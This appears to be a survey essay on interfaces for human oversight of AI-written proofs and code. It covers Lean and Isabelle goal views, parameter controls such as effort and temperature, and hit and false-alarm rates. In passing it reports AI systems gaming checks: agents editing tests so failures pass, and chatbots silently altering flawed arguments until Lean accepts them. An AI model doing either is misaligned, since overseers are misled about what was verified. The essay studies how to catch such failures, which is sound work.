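# Interfaces for Human Oversight of AI-Written Proofs and Code

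## What an overseer of AI-written proofs and code has to judge

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. Overseers of AI-written proofs and code also have to decide whether to accept the result. Much of the difficulty comes from how much there is to read. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 129 pages. The computer-checkable version, which an Anthropic research model wrote in 11 days, is 13 million lines long, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It fills 17 million lines, according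 to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it.

Overseers therefore depend on an interface, which selects some part of the work for display and offers some means of acting on it.

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs as code and a machine checks them. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are examples. This small theorem follows one in Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter for learners, and its proof has two lines:

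```lean
theorem test (p q : Prop) (h1 : p) (h2 : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro h1
  exact And.intro h2 h1
```

The line that begins with `theorem` is the statement. In English: let p and q be propositions, suppose that p holds (call this fact h1) and that q holds (call it h2); then "p and q and p" holds. The two lines below it are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. Before the first tactic runs, the situation is this:

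```lean
p q : Prop
h1 : p
h2 : q
⊢ p ∧ q ∧ p
```

The proof state consists of the facts available for use, listed above the symbol ⊢, and the goal still to be proved, which follows it. The rule `And.intro` turns a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". The first tactic applies this rule and supplies h1 as the proof of the left half, which leaves `q ∧ p` as a subgoal, an intermediate claim to prove as part of the larger proof. The second tactic proves it with h2 and h1, and the proof is complete because no goals remain. If the author had written `apply And.intro` without h1, Lean would have created two subgoals, p and `q ∧ p`.

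None of this is visible in the script itself. According to the same chapter, a reader has to predict or guess what each tactic does. The editor therefore shows the current goal in a side window when the cursor is inside the proof.

Tactics can be large, complicated programs, but the reliability of the result does not depend on them. They construct a proof term, a complete formal record of the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Lean's manual describes the kernel as only checking proof terms. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, a bug in a tactic can at worst cause a confusing error message, never an incorrect proof.

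### Coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs code over many steps with little human intervention. Suppose a user asks an agent to stop a booking program from accepting two reservations for the same room. The agent searches the project for the files that handle reservations, reads them and edits a function. It then runs the project's tests, which are short programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the output with the expected one. If a test fails, the error message is added to the agent's input and the agent edits the code again. This repeats until the tests pass or the agent reaches a limit on time or steps. The user then receives a summary and a diff, which lists the lines added and removed.

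An agent that writes proofs can run the same loop with a proof checker in place of the tests. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers this one of the best uses of language models, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and force the agent to try again. Tests give a weaker signal because they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, whereas a proof holds for every input its statement covers. An agent allowed to edit the tests can also make a failing test pass by changing it, and an overseer who sees only "all tests passed" will miss the change.

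### Inspecting, steering and verifying

An overseer of such a loop can do three things, and an interface may support one well and another hardly at all.

Inspecting means looking at the work without changing it. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026), for example, describes a browser tool for five proof assistants. When the user places the cursor just after the command that starts an induction over a list, the output pane displays the two subgoals the command created. An overseer of code inspects it by reading the diff or the error message of a failed test.

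Steering means changing what the system does next. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a developer at the verification company Galois reports that the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex steps of machine-checked proofs independently, but that he still had to act as its "project manager". In the Fermat project, people reportedly gave only occasional high-level guidance. The user of the booking program steers when she notices the agent rewriting the calendar page and tells it to leave that page alone.

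Verifying means checking whether the finished work is right. For a proof, the overseer runs the kernel and then reads the statement it accepted. For the booking program, the overseer might try to reserve the same room twice, using dates the agent did not choose.

Research on oversight in other fields makes similar distinctions. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists monitoring outputs, checking their accuracy, correcting them and taking over manual control among overseers' tasks, and uses the term causal power for the ability to influence a system's processes and outputs. A user with a scrolling log but no stop button can inspect the system's work but lacks causal power, while a user with only the button has no grounds for pressing it. Gaube and colleagues hold that intervention requires both understanding that action is needed and having the control to take it.

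### Meeting the specification and meeting the intention

A specification states precisely what a proof must establish or a program must do. Work can meet its specification and still fail to do what the user meant. Nagashima uses "verification" only for checking whether a statement follows from its assumptions, and "validation" for checking whether the statement captures the intended requirement. An overseer has to do both to know that the work is right.

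A program can satisfy its specification without doing what the user wants. For example, a program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies the specification "the output is in ascending order", and a proof assistant will accept a proof that it does. A specification for sorting also has to require that each element occur as often in the output as in the input, as ProofStudio's insertion-sort example does. The same issue arises in larger projects, where a function proved never to crash can still return the wrong answer. Nagashima cites work in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash, under stated assumptions and input bounds.

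Formal proofs carry a further risk of misformalization, where the formal statement differs in meaning from the intended claim. A program can also fail to match the proof about it. Anthropic and its partners built FlashProve, a prototype that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and the team does not guarantee that the three agree. Someone has to review the Lean statements by hand, and the developers provide an interactive visualizer to help.

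Even when a theorem is true and correctly stated, an overseer still has to judge the written argument that came with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true claim with a wrong proof. The claim was that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. When asked to write that argument in Lean, the chatbot silently replaced the factorization with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who assumed that Lean had checked the original argument would have wrongly believed it was correct.

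The same authors found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written paper requires four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the corresponding Lean code requires five and so proves something weaker. They claim only that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* likewise tells users to treat whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means as separate questions.

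### Parameter controls and goal views

Interfaces for this kind of work differ in how much of it they expose. A parameter control changes how the system runs without showing its intermediate work, for example by setting a time limit, an effort level or the number of attempts. A goal view shows the subgoals or plan the system is working on, and may let the user edit them. For the small theorem above, a parameter control would let the user give an automatic search another thirty seconds, and a goal view would show that `q ∧ p` remains to be proved. For the booking program, the parameter control might be a slider marked "effort", and the goal view might be a list of planned steps, where a user who had asked for a small repair could notice a plan to restructure the whole database.

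Some tools also show a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, or add checkpoints where the agent stops and waits for a person's decision. Permission settings limit what the agent may do without approval.

Real tools mix these elements. ProofStudio has a parameter control, a menu for choosing the search tool, and an output pane next to the source that shows subgoals. It also holds back edits proposed by its AI assistant until the user has reviewed them. If people judged proofs well with ProofStudio, that alone would not show which part had helped. Nagashima reports only informal use by one doctoral student so far. A fair comparison has to add the goal view or the trace while keeping the settings, the tasks and the AI output the same.

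The result of such a comparison is hard to predict. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Showing subgoals makes more information available, but the added text can make the one important line harder to notice, and a tidy plan may lead the overseer to overrate the work. Parameter controls avoid these risks but give no hint of where an error is.

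### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the detection of bad outputs as a signal detection problem, a framework that psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise. The signal here is an error, and the overseer responds to it by rejecting the output. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong:

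| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct outputs | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The hit rate is 15/20, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 10%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is (15 + 72)/100 = 87%, only 7 points above what a reviewer would score by accepting everything unread. Of the 77 outputs the careful reviewer accepts, 5 are wrong, about 6.5%. Accepting these wrong outputs is overreliance, while rejecting the 8 right ones is underreliance.

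Accuracy also depends on how many outputs are wrong. If only 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong and the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, the reviewer catches 15 errors and rejects 98 correct outputs, for an accuracy of 89.7%. The person who accepts everything scores 98%, so by accuracy alone, accepting everything is better than reviewing. Whether reviewing is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with the effort of a second look at correct work, but accuracy counts the two equally.

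Two reviewers can differ in how well they tell good work from bad, or merely in how suspicious they are. Signal detection theory measures the first as sensitivity and the second as the criterion. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The reviewer in the table has a sensitivity d′ of about 1.96 and a criterion c of about 0.30. A reviewer with a lower c rejects more readily. A colleague with the same d′ and a c of 0 would catch about 84% of the errors and reject about 16% of the correct outputs. Her accuracy would be about 84%, lower than the first reviewer's, although she distinguishes errors from correct outputs equally well and misses fewer errors.

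An interface can have this effect too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit recommendations, some of which contained a planted error, and varied how much detail each recommendation came with about how it had been checked. The models caught nearly every error at all levels of detail, but the most susceptible model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% with no account of the checking to 96% with the more detailed accounts. The result does not transfer directly to a person reading a proof, because the overseers were models and the evidence that exposed each error was always visible. It does show why studies of oversight should report false alarms as well as errors caught.

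### What other measures capture

User studies often report satisfaction, confidence, speed or comprehension, which are worth knowing but can't substitute for accuracy. A reviewer who accepts everything, for example, is fast but catches no mistakes. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), seven participants translated mathematical problems and their proofs into Lean, three problems with any tools they liked and three without. Access to tools raised the probability of a correct result by 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) but had no statistically significant effect on time, so a study that measured only time would have missed the benefit. Even this result measures the accuracy of what person and tool produced together, but does not show how often participants caught a tool's mistakes.

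Satisfaction is also hard to interpret. In a survey by the same team, 73.3% of respondents who sometimes or always used AI complained that it was unreliable, but kept using it. Chen and colleagues note from earlier research on human decisions that explanations can inflate people's confidence without improving their decisions.

Comprehension is the measure most easily mistaken for accuracy, because following an argument feels like checking it. The faulty proof about the cubic is easy to follow. People can also trust a proof they don't yet understand, as with the Riemann proof. According to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, the Lean Focused Research Organisation and the Mathlib Initiative reviewed the code and said the day after the announcement that they were confident in it. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated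 Press that a proof the computer accepts will very probably satisfy him too, but he answered "Not yet" when asked, in effect, whether he understood this one.

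## Controls that only adjust parameters

*Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (Luera, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than a hundred articles and treats "system and parameter manipulation" as a separate class of control that includes menus and sliders. In a prover or coding agent, these settings mostly determine how much the system computes, how varied its attempts are and when it gives up.

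### Effort, temperature, attempts and budgets

Many reasoning models have an effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high. At a higher level, the model usually writes more intermediate text before it answers, which takes longer and costs more. If a run fails at low effort and the next one succeeds at high effort, the user will probably credit the setting. But these models choose their words partly at random, so a second run can succeed after a failure even at the same setting. If a model solves a task 30% of the time at either level, 30% of users who raise the effort after a failed run will see the next run succeed.

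Temperature controls how random a language model's output is. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they have 94% and 6%, and at T = 2 they have 67% and 33%. A low temperature therefore makes the model more likely to repeat its most probable approach, and a high one makes it more likely to try others. A user who gets a different answer after raising the temperature learns that the model can produce another answer, but not which answer is right.

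*Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) describes an Isabelle prover with several interacting settings. In each round, a language model proposes commands, typically three to eight, and Isabelle tries them. The prover ranks the resulting proof states with a simple evaluation function that gives better scores to states with fewer remaining subgoals, then keeps the best B, where B is the beam width. It stops when it finds a proof, reaches the maximum number of rounds, or runs out of time.

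Suppose the beam width B is 1 and a goal about lists needs induction, which splits it into two subgoals. If another command merely rewrites the goal and leaves one subgoal, the prover keeps the rewritten goal and drops the induction. More time would probably not help, because the prover would drop induction again in the next round for the same reason. With a beam width of 2, the prover would have kept both, but a user who sees only that the search failed has no reason to suspect the width.

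Hou's prover also adjusts its own temperature, using a count of the subgoals after each round. For intermediate steps, the temperature starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 for every consecutive round in which the smallest number of subgoals has not fallen, up to 0.9. Someone with a temperature slider who couldn't see the proof would have to guess when the search had stalled.

The number of attempts is easier to reason about. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of a proof. If the statement is false, p is zero and no number of attempts will help. After 30 failures, a user can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 10% for this system and these settings, but can't tell from the failures whether the statement is false or just hard to prove.

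For proofs, extra attempts are safe in one respect, since the kernel rejects the invalid ones. Tests are a weaker filter. Suppose that each attempt at a program has a 20% chance of being right, a 5% chance of being wrong but passing the tests, and a 75% chance of failing them, and that the system returns the first program that passes:

| | Right program | Wrong program that passes | No program |
|---|---|---|---|
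| One attempt | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Up to ten attempts | 75.5% | 18.9% | 5.6% |

The user gets a working program far more often, but also gets a wrong one that looks finished nearly four times as often. In either case, one in five passing programs is wrong. On a harder task, where 1% of attempts are right and 5% are wrong but pass, five in six passing programs would be wrong, and the screen would still show "tests passed".

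Token and time budgets limit how much text the model may process and how long a run may last. A run ends when it reaches its budget, whether the system was nearly finished or had been stuck from the start. The user learns how many tokens or how much time the run used and that the work is incomplete. She doesn't learn how much work remains, which she would need to know to decide whether to extend the run.

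### Sledgehammer's time limit and fact filters

Isabelle's Sledgehammer is a good case for studying these settings because its developers have documented and measured them. When the user invokes it on a goal, it selects some hundreds of facts (available theorems and definitions) that look relevant and passes them with the goal to several external automatic provers. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer typically suggests a one-line Isabelle proof, which the user can click to insert. *Hammering Away*, Blanchette's guide from March 2025, says the provers have 30 seconds by default. Release notes by Makarius Wenzel, an Isabelle developer, list later changes to the tool, so current defaults may differ.

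Allowing more time is seldom the best remedy for a search that times out. *Sledgehammering Without ATPs* (2025) reports that Sledgehammer, with a 30-second limit, proved 72.1% of 5,000 goals from a wide range of Isabelle projects. Half of its successes took less than 0.7 seconds and 99% took less than 4, which suggests that a 60-second search would have proved few of the remaining goals.

The choice of facts often matters more. One filter scores each fact by how many symbols it shares with the goal and gives unusual symbols more weight. Another learns from earlier proofs which facts tend to be useful. The default combines the two. In a preliminary test on 1,000 goals, with 32 facts and a 10-second limit, one prover proved 30.1% of the goals with the symbol filter, 24.4% with the learned filter and 32.4% with the combination.

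A separate setting limits how many facts the filter passes on. Too few facts may leave out one that the proof needs, and too many can swamp the search. The same tests show both effects for `auto`, a built-in Isabelle command that simplifies a goal and applies standard logical rules, here with two seconds per goal:

| Facts supplied to `auto` | Goals proved | Median time for a proof |
|---|---|---|
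| 0 | 24.8% | 4 ms |
| 4 | 26.9% | 12 ms |
| 16 | 27.1% | 124 ms |
| 64 | 7.9% | 1,088 ms |

With the best single setting, 8 facts, `auto` proved 28.5% of the goals. It proved 33.9% with at least one of the eight settings tried, so about one provable goal in six needed a setting other than 8 facts. Blanchette advises users whose provers time out to try lowering the number of facts to 25 or 50, which is a sensible first guess, but users can't tell from the timeout whether the search had too many facts or lacked the right one.

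One of the paper's examples comes from a formal proof of a theorem by the mathematician Askold Khovanskii. The goal was to show that element-by-element addition of lists is associative. Isabelle's standard commands timed out, and so did Sledgehammer with its external provers. When the developers let Sledgehammer combine its fact filter with Isabelle's own proof commands, it found a one-line proof that used seven existing facts. The user had needed the right method and the right facts, and neither more time nor fewer facts was the obvious way to find them. A goal view would not have solved the problem either, because the goal was already on the screen and was correct.

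### What a setting cannot express

Three sliders with ten positions each let a user send the system one of 10³ = 1,000 possible messages, or about 10 bits of information. Six sliders would allow a million messages, but all of them would concern how to search, which is a bigger problem than their number. If the user has forgotten an assumption, such as m ≤ n in a claim about subtracting natural numbers, no slider setting can supply it. Similarly, if the owner of the booking program forgot to mention that the cleaners need an hour between guests, she cannot tell the agent with a slider, though a higher effort setting may lead it to guess this.

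The system's reply contains even less information. Blanchette's guide lists four outcomes besides success: no proof found, a timeout, exhausted resources and an unknown problem. A timeout could mean that the goal is false, a fact is missing, there are too many facts, the prover is unsuitable or the time limit was a little too short. These call for different and sometimes opposite changes. A user who tried all 1,000 combinations at 30 seconds each would wait 8 hours and 20 minutes, and if the goal were false, every run would fail.

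Sledgehammer has ways around this limit, all of which bring in content. The user can name facts for the search to include. The `abduce` option makes the tool guess at missing assumptions and display candidates that it finds sufficient to prove the goal. The `falsify` option looks for a contradiction between the goal and known facts, which would indicate a problem with the goal. Both options are off by default, and only one of the external provers supports `abduce`. The user sets `abduce` to a number, as with any other parameter, but she learns from the formula it displays. She then has to judge that formula, because an assumption can be sufficient for a proof and still not belong in the intended theorem.

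### Experiments with sliders

The most detailed measurements of how much harder extra sliders make a task come from image generation. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to turn one computer-generated face into another by moving sliders, each of which changed the image along a dimension the model had learned. Everyone worked with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and then 10 sliders, once with plain sliders and once with sliders that showed five preview images.

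Each additional slider increased the number of actions by an estimated 19% and multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 0.64, so four more sliders would reduce those odds to about a sixth of their original value. As the number of sliders grew, participants found individual sliders harder to interpret (the odds were multiplied by 0.66 per slider), and their final images were further from the target. Tiredness may explain some of the decline, since everyone started with the fewest sliders and worked up to the most, though practice should have improved their results. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once.

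The previews are more relevant to the choice between parameters and goal views. With plain sliders, people tended to start at the top and try one after another, and at first they often moved away from the target to see what each slider did. With previews, they chose sliders more selectively and overshot the correct position an estimated 28% less often. Of the 51 people who commented on how interpretable the sliders were, 37% preferred the version with previews and 8% preferred the plain one. However, Dang and colleagues found that previews did not significantly improve speed or accuracy. A goal view could likewise make overseers more deliberate and more satisfied without improving their judgements.

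The face task was also easier than most oversight tasks because participants saw the result of every move next to the target. A person who changes the temperature of a proof search may wait minutes for one word of feedback.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) tested sliders together with a display of rules in a system that makes everyday plans. The user describes what she needs, for instance a cooking schedule for a dinner party. A language model drafts a plan and extracts rules from the request, and the user reads and corrects the rules. She then sets a slider for how strictly each rule should apply. A model checker, a program that systematically tests whether a plan obeys formal rules, reports any violations.

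Twelve people each worked through two scenarios with four versions of the system: the full one, one without sliders, one without the step in which users review the rules, and one with only the language model. They rated the version without sliders as less useful than the full system (p = 0.047), but their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly on performance, ease of use or satisfaction. Ten of the twelve said that the sliders helped them express their needs. One participant, who was planning how to escort patients through a hospital, set the safety rules to 100% and a rule about accompanying patients to 70%, wanting to negotiate rather than face a yes-or-no choice.

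Four participants found the effect of the percentages unclear, and some had to guess. This is understandable, because VeriPlan checks the plan against a sample of the rules, and a rule with a lower setting is less likely to be in the sample. A rule at 50% may count in one run and not in the next, so users can't easily learn what the slider does by moving it and watching the result.

Removing the rule review had a worse effect than removing the sliders. Ratings of performance, usefulness and satisfaction all fell significantly (p = 0.0011, 0.009 and 0.007). Five people gave up on that version after at most two attempts because the system had misread their request and they could not correct it. This is only weak evidence for showing content over offering settings, because the version without the review probably also produced worse plans, and Lee and colleagues measured opinions, not how often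 people accepted a bad plan. VeriPlan's sliders are also unusually informative for parameter controls, since in the full system each one belongs to a rule that the user can read.

### Control and trust

A setting that does nothing can still change how people feel about a system. Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, showed people a social media feed with controls for what appeared in it. Some controls worked and others behaved randomly. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked, and they often blamed themselves when the results surprised them. The random controls probably passed as real partly because it is hard to judge whether a feed shows the right posts. It is also hard to judge whether a higher effort level improved a long proof search.

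Control also makes people more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants forecast outcomes such as students' test scores and chose between using their own forecasts and those of an imperfect statistical model. More of them chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the allowed adjustment (2, 5 or 10 percentile points) made little difference. Participants who could adjust the model forecast better as a result, because the model was more accurate than they were. When an overseer's job is to catch a system's mistakes, this willingness could increase overreliance.

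The adjustments in that experiment applied to the output, whereas settings such as temperature act on the process that produces it. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared the two kinds of control. They mostly reproduced the earlier result for control over the output. People were also more willing to use a model when they could choose its training algorithm, but not when they could choose its input factors. People who controlled both the process and the output were no more willing than people who controlled only one.

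None of these experiments, including GANSlider and VeriPlan, concerns proofs or code. The three studies of control and trust measured satisfaction or willingness to use a system. Their results are a reason to distrust users' praise for a slider, but they do not show how sliders affect hit rates or false-alarm rates in formal work.

Nobody appears to have published a trial that directly compares parameter controls with goal views for proofs or programs. Luera and colleagues describe how menus and sliders work and credit menus with reducing mental effort, but their survey is a taxonomy and does not compare either control with goal views. The case against using parameter controls alone so far rests on how those controls work rather than on measured judgements.

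### What parameters do well

A budget limits the work whether or not the overseer understands it. Someone who can't read Lean can still decide that a proof is worth $50 and one night of computing, and the limit will apply while she is asleep, as a permission setting would. A single setting can also cover many tasks, so a team that runs a prover on 5,000 goals can choose one time limit for all of them even though it can't look at every proof state.

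Good defaults can make even these choices unnecessary. In *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* (2012), Paulson and Blanchette describe a tool that needs no configuration and starts with a single mouse gesture, and present it as a help to beginners. According to Blanchette's later guide, most of Sledgehammer's options are for the developers' own experiments.

When the best setting varies from goal to goal, the computer can try several. The 2025 tests covered 13 of Isabelle's proof commands with eight numbers of facts, or 104 combinations, which together proved 46.8% of the 5,000 goals. At two seconds each, running them all would take nearly three and a half minutes per goal. A sequence of 32 well-chosen combinations would have proved 46.7% in 64 seconds, or in 8 seconds on eight processor threads. With such a sequence built in, the user only needs to decide how long to wait, and no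 longer has to work out how many facts a command can handle.

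## Showing the goals and subgoals of a proof

In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0 and subtraction stops there, so 2 − 5 is 0. A user who forgets this might ask a prover to show that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers a and b. The equation holds for a = 5 and b = 2, but for a = 2 and b = 5 the left side is 0 + 5 = 5, so the claim is false.

If the user can adjust only the time limit, she can raise it from 30 seconds to an hour, but the search will still fail, and she won't be able to tell from the failure message that the claim is false.

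With a goal view, she sees where the search got stuck. Lean's library contains a theorem, `Nat.sub_add_cancel`, that proves the equation on condition that the number subtracted is not the larger one. The prover applies it:

```lean
theorem cancel (a b : Nat) : a - b + b = a := by
  apply Nat.sub_add_cancel
```

The condition then becomes the remaining goal:

```lean
a b : Nat
⊢ b ≤ a
```

Nothing above the line says how a and b compare, so the user can see which assumption is missing. She adds it to the statement as h, and the proof goes through:

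```lean
theorem cancel (a b : Nat) (h : b ≤ a) : a - b + b = a := by
  apply Nat.sub_add_cancel
  exact h
```

She could also have restated the claim for integers, where the equation needs no assumption. She cannot tell from the goal view which repair is right. If a and b describe a bank account that can be overdrawn, she needs integers, because the version with the extra assumption would leave out every overdraft.

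The example also depends on a helpful first step. If the prover had tried induction on b, it would have proved the case b = 0 and then got stuck here:

```lean
a n : Nat
ih : a - n + n = a
⊢ a - (n + 1) + (n + 1) = a
```

This goal is also unprovable, because it is false when n = a. But it looks like the original claim with some 1s added, so a user could easily conclude that the prover needs more time.

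A prover can reach a false subgoal even when the original claim is true. For example, to prove a × c ≤ b × c, it may apply a theorem that requires a ≤ b. If a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, the original claim is true but the subgoal a ≤ b is false. An overseer who sees a false subgoal therefore has to work out whether the claim is wrong or the prover took a bad step.

### How a goal view works

The proof assistant fills a proof-state panel, such as the side window in Lean's editor, by running the script up to the cursor and sending the resulting facts and goals to the editor. The author of the proof does no extra work. The user can change the goals only by editing the script or the statement, after which the assistant recomputes them.

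*Interactive Theorem Proving* (Aitken, Gray and colleagues, 1995) describes the proof state as a tree. The original claim is the root, each tactic splits a goal into simpler ones, and the leaves are the goals that remain.

The author can also state intermediate claims in advance and give them names. In the next example, the theorem subtracts b and c from a and then adds them back:

```lean
theorem cancel_twice (a b c : Nat) (h : b + c ≤ a) :
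    a - b - c + c + b = a := by
  have h1 : c ≤ a - b := by sorry
  have h2 : a - b - c + c = a - b := Nat.sub_add_cancel h1
  have h3 : b ≤ a := by sorry
  rw [h2]
  exact Nat.sub_add_cancel h3
```

Each `have` line introduces a named claim. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts the claim provisionally and issues a warning. The last two lines use h2 to simplify the goal to a − b + b = a and then finish with h3. The proof skeleton has two gaps, h1 and h3.

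A skeleton is easier to revise than a finished script because the user can change the plan before anyone fills in the details. She can reword a claim, delete it or insert another, and Lean will check whether the rest still fits together. She can also give each gap to a person or an AI system as a separate task. But a skeleton without errors shows only that the claims would be enough to prove the theorem if they were true. If the author had forgotten the assumption h, Lean would accept the same skeleton with the same warning, even though nobody could fill either gap.

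Large projects often use a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language that divides a proof into definitions and lemmas and records which ones each lemma uses. Contributors link each entry to its Lean counterpart, and software draws the entries as a graph, coloured to show progress. A contributor can then prove one lemma without understanding the whole project. If someone changes the statement of a lemma, the graph shows which later results may break. Reviewers can also use it to find the definitions that the main theorem depends on. Lean checks only the formal version of each entry, so people still have to compare it with the written one.

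### AI provers with goal views

*OpenProver* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents an open-source prover that lets the user read its plan and interrupt its work. One language model, the Planner, decides what to try and assigns tasks to others, the Workers. A task might be to prove a lemma, split a theorem into subgoals or search for counterexamples. When a Worker finishes a task, another model, a Verifier, checks the result for flaws without seeing the Worker's reasoning. The Planner keeps a short page called the Whiteboard, where it is instructed to note the current plan, failed attempts and ideas for later. Longer results go into a repository, which accepts Lean code only if it passes Lean's check.

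In a terminal window, the user can watch the models' output as it appears, look back at earlier steps, stop a Worker whose approach seems unpromising, or interrupt the Planner with written advice. In manual mode, the Planner also waits for her approval before carrying out each set of actions. For the subtraction claim, she might reject a plan to assign five Workers to an induction proof and ask for a counterexample search first.

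The Whiteboard is less reliable than a proof-state panel. A proof assistant computes the panel's goals from the script, but the Planner writes the Whiteboard and could leave out a difficulty or list a lemma as done when Lean has not checked it.

Kripner and Straka tested OpenProver on 185 theorems from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. With the language model Kimi K2.5, OpenProver proved 57.3% of them, compared with 36.8% when the same model worked in a single long conversation with the same token budget. With Leanstral, the figures were 28.1% and 21.1%. OpenProver ran in autonomous mode, so the scores are evidence for its division of labour, not for its interface. Kripner and Straka report no user evaluation.

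In *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025), the goal view is the user's own written proof. A language model translates each sentence into Isabelle, which tries to verify it along with the earlier steps. Verified sentences turn green. If a sentence fails, the user can rewrite it, request another translation or put it on hold. A sentence on hold turns yellow, and later steps may rely on it as if it were proved, much like a `sorry` in Lean. When the user enters "QED", the system combines the steps and checks whether they prove the theorem.

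A sentence that fails to turn green may still be correct. Hu and colleagues tested StepProof on a set of school-level word problems that came with correct solutions. Using Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and up to ten attempts, the system verified at least one step in 49.5% of the solutions and every step in 27.9%. A person who rejected every solution that was not entirely green would have wrongly rejected 72.1% of them. In a separate test on 100 number theory problems, lightly editing the wording of the proofs to suit the checker raised the share that were fully verified from 6% to 12%. Neither test measured how people used the colours.

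### LeanSide in a university course

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for students who write proofs in ordinary language and don't know Lean. The system divides a student's proof into small steps, turns each one into a Lean lemma with `sorry` in place of its proof, and then tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. To show how it interpreted each step, it translates the Lean back into ordinary language and displays the result next to the student's text. Steps that pass turn green, and steps that fail get an error message.

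The students were taking an advanced undergraduate course in linear algebra. In 23 usable two-hour sessions, they submitted 137 proofs of their own, and experts from the research team judged every step. The system rejected only 40 (4%) of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully. But one rejected step is enough to reject a whole proof, and the system marked 11 of 56 correct proofs (20%) as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete.

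LeanSide's translations were least reliable where students had made mistakes. The experts found that it had changed the meaning of 2% of the correct steps but 19% of the incorrect ones (22 of 117). A typical incorrect step left out a transpose, the operation that swaps a matrix's rows and columns, so the sizes of the matrices no longer matched. Lean rejected such statements, so the language model revised them until Lean accepted them, and so corrected the student's mistake. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen's chatbot had done the same with the faulty proof about the cubic polynomial. In LeanSide the student could at least compare the two versions, and on 11 occasions students found their own mistake because the system's version differed from what they had written.

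Guo and colleagues also compared the students' judgements with the experts'. The results translate directly into hit rates and false-alarm rates:

| What the student had to notice | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The system had changed the meaning of a step | 83% | 13% |
| The system's feedback was wrong | 99% | 9% |

These are good results for people who couldn't write a Lean proof themselves, but an overseer of AI-written proofs would probably do worse. The students were checking translations of their own arguments, so they already knew what each step should mean. Each time feedback appeared, the researchers also asked them whether the system had understood them and whether the feedback was accurate. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the display contributed.

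The colours seem to have drawn students' attention away from some mistakes. Students looked first at the steps with error messages, and the mistranslations they overlooked were usually in green steps, where the system had proved something other than what the student meant. To counter this, LeanSide requires students to confirm the system's reading of every step before they hand in an assignment. Most students did this only at the end, when an early mistranslation might already have caused errors in later steps.

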